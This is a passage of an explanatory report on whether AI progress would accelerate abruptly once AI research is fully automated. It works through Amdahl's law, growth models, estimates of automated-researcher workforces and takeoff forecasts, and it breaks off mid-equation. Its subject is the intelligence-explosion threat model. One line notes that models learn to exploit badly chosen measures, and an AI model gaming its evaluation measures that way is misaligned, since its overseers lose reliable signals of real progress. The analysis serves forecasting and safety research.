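# Would AI progress accelerate abruptly once AI research is fully automated?

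## The question and the terms it needs

"Takeoff" means the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) that matters a little to AI that matters more than almost anything else. Its speed and smoothness depend heavily on AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of building better AI systems, because AI companies now use their existing systems for parts of that work. Better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Forecasters disagree about how the pace of progress would change as a result. According to one argument, AI would improve smoothly for years, with no great leap from one model to the next, until it could do the last research task that still needed people. The pace of improvement would then change abruptly. Whether smooth progress is compatible with this abrupt change depends on which quantity changes suddenly and what counts as the last task.

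### AI research as a chain of tasks

An improvement to an AI model starts as an idea. A researcher chooses it from many others, writes code to test it, runs an experiment on a cluster of chips, and judges whether the results would hold at a larger scale. If they would, the idea goes into the next large training run, which can take months. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of AI researchers and policy experts, divides this work between the two main jobs at AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which projects get computing power. Research engineers write and debug code, keep experiments from crashing, find efficiency gains and assemble datasets. The report also ranks the tasks by how hard they seem to automate, from software engineering as the easiest, through conducting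 experiments and then proposing them, to strategy and leadership as the hardest.

AI research can also be divided more finely. The research group Epoch AI drew up a list of AI R&D tasks because O*NET, a standard catalogue of occupations, was too coarse to track automation. For example, O*NET's first task for computer research scientists is, roughly, to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI, sorts their work into the six phases of Epoch's list: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The phases form a loop, and OpenAI notes that a failure in any phase can hold up the whole loop.

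What counts as AI taking over one of these tasks is less obvious. Technical troubleshooting at OpenAI is a fairly clear case. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers brought their broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) got better at fixing them, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Longer tasks are a less clear case, because over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning also remained a tiny part of what the agents produced.

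The distinction between AI that assists researchers and AI that replaces them matters a good deal for whether progress would accelerate abruptly. Toner and colleagues chose not to draw it, which is reasonable for a survey of current practice. But if AI does nine-tenths of a task and a person does the rest, the whole research loop may still have to wait for that person. This report therefore counts a task as taken over by AI only when the work goes on about as well without a person doing any of it. The human share is the fraction of AI R&D tasks that AI has not yet taken over.

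### Level, rate and labour uplift

People discussing AI progress often confuse three quantities. The level of capability is what the best AI systems can do at a given moment. The rate of improvement is how quickly that level rises. Labour uplift is how many times faster AI makes researchers' own work.

Suppose bricklayers building a wall get a new tool that lets them lay bricks three times as fast. The wall is no higher when the tool arrives, but it rises faster from then on, so a graph of its height would show a bend that day and no step. The wall probably won't rise three times as fast, because mortar still needs time to set and the lorry still brings the same number of bricks each day. In this analogy, the wall's height is the level of capability, the number of courses laid per day is the rate, and the factor of three is the labour uplift.

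The same gap between faster workers and faster progress appears in AI research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, worked through an example that starts from a figure published by the AI company Anthropic: in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa supposed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. In a standard economic model, labour uplift is then the increase in code raised to the power of coding's share of the time:

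U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Progress also depends on computing power, which AI assistance does not multiply. Using a rough estimate that weights labour at 0.55 and computing power at 0.45, Kwa got an overall speedup of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. This is the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would without AI's help. Eight times the code therefore yields less than twice the progress, and on the same weights, doubling the pace of progress would take a labour uplift of about 3.5. The inputs are uncertain, since AI may write longer code for the same function or code that isn't much needed, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling. But the order of the three numbers does not depend on these details. The increase in code is larger than the labour uplift, which is larger than the progress multiplier.

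"Discontinuous" progress can also refer to either level or rate. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* allows for both a jump in what AI can do and a jump in how fast it improves. Both may already have happened on a small scale. Epoch AI fitted trends to several measures of AI capability, and on most of them, reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, brought a one-off jump in performance and improved two to three times as fast as other models.

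Of the two, a step in the rate is much harder to see at first. Suppose the pace of AI progress doubled overnight. After a month, AI would be one month ahead of where it would otherwise have been, which few people outside the company would notice. After two years, the lead would have grown to two years.

### What counts as full automation

Two people who give different dates for the full automation of AI research may be forecasting different events. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence, points out that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition alone can double or triple the number of years in their forecast.

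One way to define the milestone is by what the AI system can do. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson define it as a system that can substitute for any remote R&D worker at a leading AI company. "Remote" excludes physical work such as making chips, which suits their question of whether AI progress could then keep accelerating through better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. They call such acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

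Cotra's definition instead considers the leading AI company. AI has fully automated AI R&D if that company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on the relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Cotra calls the threshold arbitrary, but it implies that having the staff would speed up the company's progress by less than a third compared with having none.

The two tests can give different results. A system that matches every researcher except the best research directors fails the remote-worker test, but it might pass the firing test if the company could manage tolerably without those directors. AI that could replace any single worker but cost too much to run in large numbers would pass the remote-worker test and fail the firing test. Eth and Davidson treat the number of automated researchers as a separate step in their argument. They expect that companies could soon run far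 more of them than there are leading human researchers.

Why ask about removing people at all, when one could ask how much AI adds? Cotra's answer uses farming. Modern machinery has multiplied what a farm produces, and yields would probably fall by well over 90% without it. But if nobody could do any farm work, the tractors would stand idle and output would fall by 100%, just as it would have done in the year 1000. A huge contribution from machines is compatible with total dependence on people. Cotra marks three points on the way out of that dependence:

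- **Adequacy:** machines can make some progress with no people at all, however badly.
- **Parity:** removing the machines would hurt more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would make things go faster, as it does in chess, where a human partner only gets in the computer's way.

Full automation, as defined by the 25% test, comes somewhat after parity. In 2026 Cotra thought that AI research had probably not reached even adequacy, and that agents working alone would get stuck within weeks. Cotra also conceded that nobody would notice when AI reached adequacy, because no company would hand its research to AI that was barely capable of it. The wide gap between adequacy and the 25% test matters for the argument about a last task. At parity, AI labour as a whole already contributes more than human labour, but automation is still partial because people may still be much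 better at several things that progress depends on. Full automation in the strict sense requires that AI can do every AI R&D task, so that removing all human researchers would hardly slow progress.

### From the intelligence explosion to automated research

The classic argument for runaway AI progress comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity (*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, 1965). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument does not show that each improvement would come as quickly as the one before, or that the gains would not shrink. It also starts with a machine already superior to everyone, so it does not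 cover the years in which machines do a tenth or a half of the designers' work.

Much of the later dispute has been about those years. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated them on a blog in 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected gradual progress like the Industrial Revolution, in which each invention helps people make the next over decades. Yudkowsky argued that once AI rewrites its own methods of thinking, progress should either stall or keep accelerating, because anything in between would need an unlikely balance of forces. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then classified takeoffs by duration in his book *Superintelligence*. In AI Impacts' summary, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a fast one lasts minutes to days.

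In 2018, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano redefined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This rested on a definition of continuous progress in which AI is one more, faster step in a growth process that has been speeding up for millennia, with no break in its level or rate. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of any technology is easier to build and usually arrives first. AI that improves itself less quickly should therefore come before AI that improves itself very quickly, and the world would already look strange by the time the more powerful version came. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that "slow" here really means "smooth", and that a smooth takeoff may well come sooner because useful early AI speeds up later progress.

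Yudkowsky replied that precursors always exist but need not matter much (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). An almost-critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the first critical one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but not ones that flew a bit more slowly. A system with 95% of the final technology may have almost none of its effect. This is a fair objection to inferring smooth effects from smooth technological progress, but it does not by itself show that AI has such a threshold. The nuclear case is persuasive mainly because physics explains why a chain reaction must have one. The two sides were closer than their labels suggest, since both expected very fast progress once AI reached human level and differed over what would come before.

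The idea of automated research reopened the dispute because it offered a possible threshold that doesn't depend on a secret ingredient of intelligence. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, Davidson redefined takeoff speed as the time between AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that can automate all of them. This shifted the debate from the nature of intelligence to how the pace of progress responds as AI's share of the work goes from 1% to 50% to 100%. By 2026 the question had also become practical. In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Outside evaluators had begun to examine how much AI was speeding up research, as in METR's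 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Credible forecasts still varied widely. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, considered it plausible that progress before 2030 would plateau, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, and gave AI that speeds up AI research as one possible cause of acceleration.

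Some of the disagreement arises because people picture automation differently. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants kept talking past each other for this reason, and that each camp could explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other. Three pictures matter most. In the first, the remaining human tasks limit progress until AI takes over the last of them, and then the pace jumps. This follows Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up part of a process helps only until the unchanged part takes up most of the time. In the second, AI's help compounds throughout, so the pace climbs steeply but without a break and is already high when AI takes over the last human task. In the third, bottlenecks persist because people keep finding new work that AI cannot do, or because scarce computing power and the time experiments take limit the pace even after AI can do all the researchers'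 work.

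## The case for a sudden jump when the last human task is automated

The pace of research would jump when the last human task is automated only if the remaining human work severely limited research until then, and if the automated researchers replacing people were numerous and fast. If human work limited research only slightly, most of the speedup would come earlier. If automated researchers were few and slow, removing the limit would change little.

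### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only part of a program, because some steps have to run one after another. Similarly, when people and AI share a research project, faster AI speeds up only the AI's part of the work.

Suppose AI takes over a share p of the project and does it s times as fast as people did. The human share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The automated part now takes p/s of the original time. The whole project therefore takes (1 − p) + p/s of its original time, and the speedup is the inverse of that fraction:

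speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project would take humans 100 days, but AI does 90% of the work 100 times faster. The human part still takes 10 days and AI's part takes 0.9 days, so the project takes 10.9 days and goes about 9 times faster. Even if AI were infinitely fast, the human work would still take 10 days, so the project could never go more than 10 times faster.

| Share of the work AI does (p) | Speedup if AI is 10 times faster | Speedup if AI is 100 times faster | Speedup if AI is 1,000 times faster |
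|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

If AI is 100 times faster than people, automating the first 99% of the work raises the speedup from 1 to 50, and automating the last 1% raises it from 50 to 100. Going from 50% to 51% automated adds only 0.04. Someone who extrapolated from the first half of the process would badly underestimate the final speedup.

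The size of the final jump depends on how fast AI is, though. If AI does a share p of the work and is s times as fast as people, automating the rest makes research p + s(1 − p) times as fast as it was just before. When AI already does 99% of the work, automating the last 1% makes research about 11 times as fast if s is 1,000, twice as fast if s is 100, and only 9% faster if s is 10. The final jump is therefore large only if AI is far faster than people at the tasks it does and the remaining human share is still large compared with 1/s.

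In practice AI speeds up different tasks by different amounts. To extend the formula, we divide each task's share of the time by its own speedup, add up the results and take the inverse. If AI makes a tenth of the work 100 times faster and half of it twice as fast, but is useless for the other 40%, the overall speedup is only 1/(0.001 + 0.25 + 0.4), or about 1.5, despite the hundredfold gain on some of the work.

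People have mostly used Amdahl's law to argue against fast takeoff. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (Newman, 2025) applies it to AI 2027, a scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence. Newman imagines AI research as 200 activities, with AI vastly superhuman at 150 of them, moderately superhuman at 40 and no better than people at the last 10. If those 10 make up at least 1% of the workload, progress can be at most 100 times faster.

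Commenters replied that AI doesn't have to be more skilled than people to do a task faster. An AI that equals a good researcher at those 10 activities but thinks 30 times as fast finishes them 30 times as fast. In *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman accepted that he had misunderstood what the scenario meant by a "superhuman AI researcher", though he still found the very high speedups hard to believe. By the commenters' reasoning, a jump only requires AI to be good enough at the last task that nobody waits for a person, because the task then goes from human speed to machine speed.

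### The same limit in economics

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found a similar threshold in their work on AI and economic growth. They modelled production, including the production of new ideas, as a set of tasks that machines gradually take over. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, explosive growth requires machines to do every task, because essential tasks that improve slowly hold back total output even if machines improve without limit at the rest. Explosive growth can begin before full automation if tasks can replace one another more easily.

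Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, considers a single laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. Three things determine how much AI speeds up the laboratory's research: the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive AI is at them, and how strongly the tasks left to people hold back the rest. In the extreme case where no amount of one task can make up for a shortage of another, the formula for the rate of progress becomes Amdahl's law, with AI's cost advantage over people in place of s.

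Jones also derived that a 1% improvement in AI's productivity speeds up research by 1% multiplied by the machines' share of the research budget. As AI gets better at a fixed set of tasks, the laboratory can spend less on those tasks and more on people for the others, so the machines' share falls and each further improvement matters less. In the Amdahl case, with 99% of tasks automated and a hundredfold cost advantage, machines take about half the budget and a 1% improvement in AI makes research about 0.5% faster. With a thousandfold advantage, the same improvement makes research only 0.09% faster. But if AI does all the tasks, the whole budget goes to machines and a 1% improvement makes research 1% faster.

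This is a better reason to expect a threshold than the table alone, because it covers what happens after the last task is automated as well as the jump at that step. Better AI has less and less effect on the pace of research until full automation, after which every improvement has its full effect. However, Jones takes the share of automated tasks as given, so does not predict how quickly a laboratory would get from 99% to 100%.

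### A workforce that companies can copy

A company that wants more human researchers has to find, hire and train them. If AI can do all of a researcher's work, the company can instead run more copies on its chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, whereas leading companies employ thousands. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, and the range allows for a tenfold error either way.

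The estimate generously assumes that a working day's worth of tokens yields a working day's worth of expert research, and that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as current systems. It also counts all the computing power OpenAI uses to run models, though some of that power would still be needed to serve customers. Even so, the gap between thousands and millions leaves room for a large error.

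The timing of a jump depends most on the cost assumption. Forethought considered a case in which the first AI able to do all AI research needs thousands of seconds to match one second of human thought. Ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Full automation would therefore bring little immediate change, and the workforce would grow as running costs fell. If efficiency doubled every six months, Forethought's estimate of the rate in early 2025, cutting the cost a thousandfold would take about five years. Accelerating progress would shorten this, but the change would still not be a jump.

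Once research is fully automated, the amount of research labour is roughly

labour = compute × efficiency

where compute is the computing power available for running AI researchers and efficiency is how much research each unit of it buys. Better software raises efficiency, so software progress itself enlarges the workforce, with no new chips. According to Chan and colleagues, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand an automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

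### Whether the loop speeds up or fades

A bigger workforce of automated researchers improves software faster, and better software lets the same chips run more researchers. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Forethought illustrated this with automated researchers who each write one paper a month. The first researcher doubles the software's efficiency after two papers, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months and progress is slowing down. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half and progress is speeding up. Progress stays at the same pace if the second doubling takes four papers, twice as many as the first.

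Returns to research effort, written r, measure this. In Forethought's definition, r is how many times software doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far. Chan and colleagues used a standard equation from the economics of innovation, in which A is the quality of the software and E is effective research labour:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much more progress additional labour brings, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. Under full automation, labour E is proportional to software quality A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). As software improves, this growth rate rises if r = λ/β is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

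In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r from historical data. Their central estimates for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, and all three would mean accelerating progress. Chan and colleagues report that the 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values at which progress would slow down. Earlier estimates that Forethought collected also varied, at 1.4 for computer vision and 0.8 for computer chess.

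Chan and colleagues then used the central estimates to calculate how progress would speed up. Averaging across the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. The growth rate becomes ten times higher after about 8.5 doublings. This would take about 17 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an estimate based on how quickly training has been getting more efficient. By then, a year's worth of progress at the present pace would take about five weeks.

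The calculation starts from the present rate of software progress and leaves out any boost from suddenly having millions of researchers. It therefore describes a smooth acceleration from full automation onward, with no initial jump. Including that one-off boost would shorten the 17 months. But the equation can't hold for long, because if the doublings kept getting shorter in the same proportion, infinitely many of them would fit into about 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that economists have tested such equations on growth rates of a few percent a year, far below the rates in question.

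The estimates of r may also be wrong for reasons that the intervals don't capture. Ho and Whitfill measured how efficiently researchers could train AI, but the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently AI runs. Computing power also grew quickly over the same period, so some of the progress credited to researchers' ideas may have come from bigger computers. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains at large scale but fairly small ones at small scale. If bigger computers did contribute, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips, and allowing for limits on experiment compute might push it below 1. The estimates could also be too low. They mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and a gain in researchers' ability may be worth more than the same gain in their numbers if many mediocre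 researchers can't replace one excellent one.

The best argument for a threshold close to full automation combines r with Amdahl's law. While people still do some tasks, a 1% improvement in software adds less than 1% to effective research labour. Progress accelerates by itself only if that smaller percentage, multiplied by r, is above 1. If r is 1.4, a 1% improvement in software has to add at least 0.72% to research labour. For that to happen, AI must do more than about 99.6% of the work if it is 100 times faster than people, and more than about 99.96% if it is 1,000 times faster. So if the human share of the work stays fixed, the feedback loop weakens as AI gets faster, because the human tasks take up a growing share of the total time.

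In practice, the human share would not stay fixed, because better AI would take over more tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which software and hardware research are automated quickly enough to set off an explosion despite the remaining bottlenecks. The 99.6% threshold therefore depends on the simplifying assumption of a fixed share, and progress could begin to accelerate by itself well before AI takes over the last task.

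### How much faster fully automated research would be

The size of any jump depends on how much an enormous automated workforce would speed up research without more chips. There is no direct evidence on this, so the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed a thought experiment that starts from the reverse case, a company with much less labour than today's. It compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing power.

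| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | None better than the median at NormalCorp | Mixed, with some of the best in the field | All world-class |
| Time to work in | One week | One year | 50 years |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after full automation, when its researchers think 50 times as fast and so do 50 years of work in one. SlowCorp has as many chip-hours as NormalCorp but only a week to use them. Greenblatt guessed that NormalCorp would match all of SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of the time it has. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, and larger in the number of researchers, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold. Greenblatt's best guess was about 20 times.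 This figure is for progress in algorithms, so AI progress as a whole would speed up by less.

The comparison is aimed at people who think that SlowCorp would be crippled but that AutomatedCorp would hardly outpace NormalCorp. They need to explain why extra research labour would stop being useful at roughly the amount companies have now. Greenblatt made the point by imagining aliens who are 50 times slower than humans and have only median researchers. To them, human AI companies would be the fantastic automated future, and the same argument for diminishing returns would have led them to expect little from it.

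The two steps may differ partly because companies have organised their research around the labour and chips they have. A company suddenly limited to one week could not finish even a normal training run, and each of its researchers would have more than 600,000 advanced chips to use. Much of its failure would come from the sudden change. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have developed shorter training runs and more automatic ways of choosing experiments, and might do much better. This objection seems right, and it weakens the intuition behind the tenfold figure. But it also applies to AutomatedCorp, which would start with methods designed for a small and slow workforce.

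Another objection is that researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. A thousand groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Under a severe duplication penalty of the kind economists sometimes assume, 50 times as many researchers would contribute only about 5 times as much (50^0.4 ≈ 4.8). Greenblatt answered that AutomatedCorp's researchers would also be 50 times faster, and that duplication doesn't reduce the benefit of speed in the same way. His estimate therefore depends mainly on whether fast researchers can keep making progress without more experiments.

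Forethought's rougher guess is that the doubling time for software would fall from about six months to one or two months, a speedup of three to six times. The gap between that range and a 20-fold speedup suggests how little anyone knows about the size of the effect.

### Patel's argument from mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within months. He based this on recent progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Models did this through persistence and wide knowledge of neighbouring fields, and showed little sign that they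 could pose deep new questions.

Patel thinks this combination of skills would go further in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want proofs only as a means to understanding, whereas an AI company wants a recipe that trains better models, whether or not anyone understands why it works. Researchers can also check whether a recipe works, for example by measuring how well a model predicts text outside its training data or how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game.

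Cindy Wu objected that choosing a good measure is most of the work, because models learn to exploit bad ones. Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that real advances in AI tend to improve many measures at once. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, for example, but it also worked for generating text and images. The reply is good evidence that people can recognise a breakthrough once they have it. But people chose the measures in those cases and noticed when a better score didn't reflect a real advance, so the reply is weaker evidence that a company could leave the choice of measures to AI.

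In the same reply, Patel said he expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. OpenAI released those models about six years apart, so he is predicting roughly six years of progress in one. His prediction is about the year after AI becomes excellent at research, and it doesn't require a sudden change on the day that happens.

His argument counts against a jump at the last task. If AI can make great progress without the ability to ask profound questions, the hardest human task may not hold research back very much. A company could let AI try thousands of well-defined ideas while people kept choosing the broad direction, and much of the speedup would come while people were still doing that job.

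### From a large speedup to a sudden one

Most of these authors predict a large speedup after full automation, which is a weaker claim than predicting a jump when the last task is automated. Greenblatt compared a company before automation with one after it and did not specify how progress would change between the two. His scenario also allowed some time after the first full automation for running costs to fall. Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop that strengthens as AI replaces people on a growing share of tasks. Forethought expects progress to speed up before full automation, partly because people would have more time for the tasks that only they can do. Its case for a software intelligence explosion does not depend on a sudden leap in AI capabilities.

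*An apple picking model for AI R&D* comes closest to the stronger claim. It argues that AI unable to complete the whole research loop would run into diminishing returns, even if a later system that could complete it would not. If so, experiments with the AI of the next year or two might be little guide to the effects of full automation. Aghion, Jones and Jones also find a threshold, but their result applies to an idealised economy and is not a forecast for AI companies.

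Full automation would cause a sudden jump only if AI's effect on the pace of research was still small just before the last task was automated. If fully automated research is 20 times faster than research by people alone, but AI was already making research 10 times faster shortly before, automating the last task only doubles the pace. Partial automation would also have used up some of the easier discoveries, leaving fewer for the automated workforce. Amdahl's law implies a small earlier speedup only under assumptions that real research may not meet.

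One assumption behind the table is that every unit of progress needs the tasks in fixed proportions. But researchers choose those proportions partly by what each task costs. If writing code and running small tests became almost free, they would do much more of both, and they might test 50 ideas instead of asking their best colleague to pick one. Wherever plentiful automated work can partly make up for scarce human work, progress before full automation is faster than the table implies, and the jump at full automation is smaller.

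Amdahl's law also assumes that the human part takes as long as before, but a company could shorten it by moving engineers who no longer have to write code to the tasks that AI can't do. Suppose AI does 99% of the work 100 times faster, and the extra people halve the time needed for the other 1%. The speedup before full automation is then 67 instead of 50, and automating the rest multiplies the pace by 1.5 instead of 2. How much the extra people help depends on the task. Fifty engineers can share the work of checking results, but they may be no help to a research director deciding between two approaches.

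Finally, a jump requires AI to take over the last task all at once. A task like "deciding what to work on" covers everything from the settings of tomorrow's test to the company's plans for the next two years, and AI will probably manage the small decisions first. As the human share fell from 1% to 0.5% and then to 0.1%, the speedup in the table's middle column would rise from 50 to 67 and then to 91. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, similarly argues that self-improving AI in general won't begin at a precise moment, although it is still useful to speak of a time when it has clearly begun. People would experience a jump if AI took over that last 1% in a week, but a steep climb to the same speed if it took two years.

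## The case for a steep but gradual rise

Any jump in the pace of progress when AI takes over the last research task would be smaller if plentiful automated work could partly make up for scarce human work, or if people could move to the tasks that AI can't yet do. If both are possible, most of the speedup may come before then, and the pace would rise steeply but without a sudden jump.

### Davidson's forecast of 2023

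Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), was an early attempt to estimate the speed of such a climb. It measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Davidson guessed that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20% of them. Davidson then simulated how quickly companies would achieve that increase by spending more and by improving their chips and software. It took about 12 years if people did all the research, and about 5 if AI did a growing share of it along the way.

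Davidson then ran the simulation many times with different inputs. The median time from 20% to 100% automation was about 3 years for tasks across the economy and 4.3 years for tasks in AI software and chip research. Research takes longer on this measure because AI would probably reach 20% there much earlier. For research tasks, the middle 80% of runs took between 1.6 and 14.6 years.

Suppose that, in the model, AI takes over half of the research tasks. People can now spend all their time on the other half, so each of those tasks gets twice as much human work as before. If AI keeps up on its own half, output doubles. But AI labour soon becomes plentiful, and it can partly make up for the scarcity of human work. Davidson's best guess was that this could raise output by up to another factor of four, for a total increase of between 2 and 8 times. With 75% of tasks automated, the range was about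 4 to 60 times. In general, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x), which is Amdahl's limit, and 1/(1 − x)³.

Astral Codex Ten compared the resulting curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away. It also found that most changes to the inputs in the online version of the model moved the explosion to a different date without removing it. The explosion disappeared when human and AI work were almost impossible to substitute for each other, or when extra researchers working in parallel added almost nothing.

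The forecast's dates now look too late. Davidson's median year for AI able to do every cognitive task was 2043, and in the model investors recognized AI's potential in about 2034, which Astral Codex Ten called far too late at the time. The curve is smooth partly because Davidson assumed that AI capabilities improve continuously with research effort and effective compute. So the forecast isn't evidence against a sudden leap in capabilities, but it does show that research can speed up a lot during partial automation if capabilities improve smoothly.

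### How much research gets done at each stage

A newer model, from Tadepalli's (2026) *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows a more exact comparison with Amdahl's law. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objected to the usual way of counting AI researchers, in which enough weak ones can replace any strong one. That would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separated two ways AI can improve. Capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, so the human share is 1 − α. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do.

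A company in this model has a fixed amount of human labour, L, and a fixed stock of chips. The chips supply AI labour, X, which grows as efficiency improves. L and X are both measured in units of one researcher's work. AI can work only on the automated tasks, while people can work on any task.

How well the company does depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one research task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, no amount of extra code makes up for a badly designed experiment. Tadepalli considers values between 0 and 1, where every task is still essential but a company can make more progress by doing much more of the tasks that have become easier.

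If the company divides its people and AI among the tasks in the best possible way, its research capacity is

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Because σ is below 1, the power on X is negative, so the first term shrinks towards zero as AI labour becomes abundant. What remains is a ceiling set by the human tasks:

ceiling = L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

With no substitution, σ is 0 and the ceiling is L/(1 − α). This is Amdahl's limit for infinitely fast AI, so capacity can at most double when half the tasks are automated and rise tenfold when 90% are. With σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the ceilings at those two levels of automation are about 6 and 370 times L. Davidson's upper bound of 1/(1 − x)³ is the same formula with σ = 2/3.

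Capacity also can't exceed L + X, the company's total labour, and it reaches that limit once α passes X/(L + X). If AI labour is 99 times human labour, this threshold is 99%. At that point, AI does 99% of the tasks with 99% of the labour, and people do the remaining 1% with the other 1%. Every task already gets an equal amount of labour, so automating the last 1% adds no capacity.

The table gives research capacity as a multiple of L, for that company and for one with a much larger AI workforce.

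| Share of tasks automated | X = 99L, σ = 0.61 | X = 99L, σ near 0 | X = 9,999L, σ = 0.61 | X = 9,999L, σ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 2 | 5.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 68 | 10 | 315 | 10 |
| 99% | 100 | 100 | 7,800 | 100 |
| 99.99% or more | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In Tadepalli's model, automating the last 1% makes no difference when AI labour is 99 times human labour, even with σ near 0. In the Amdahl table, automating the last 1% doubled the speedup when AI was 100 times faster than people. The results differ because people and AI work at the same time in Tadepalli's model but take turns under Amdahl's law.

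However, automating the last 1% of tasks adds nothing in this example only because the amount of AI labour puts the threshold at 99%. With 9,999 times as much AI labour as human labour, the threshold moves to 99.99%. Automating the last 1% then multiplies capacity by about 1.3 if σ is 0.61, and by 100 if σ is near 0. This larger workforce is closer to Chan and colleagues' estimate of millions of automated researchers. So the claim that the last task hardly matters holds only if σ is fairly high or the AI workforce is modest.

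Progress would also speed up by less than research capacity grows, because extra researchers duplicate each other's work and need chips to run experiments, a need the model leaves out. Ten thousand times the capacity would make progress far less than ten thousand times faster, so every step in the table, including the last, would be smaller.

### An explosion without a last task

If AI never quite takes over every task, can progress still accelerate without limit? In Tadepalli's model it can. AI's capability depends on the level of technology, A, through

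α = 1 − A^(−μ)

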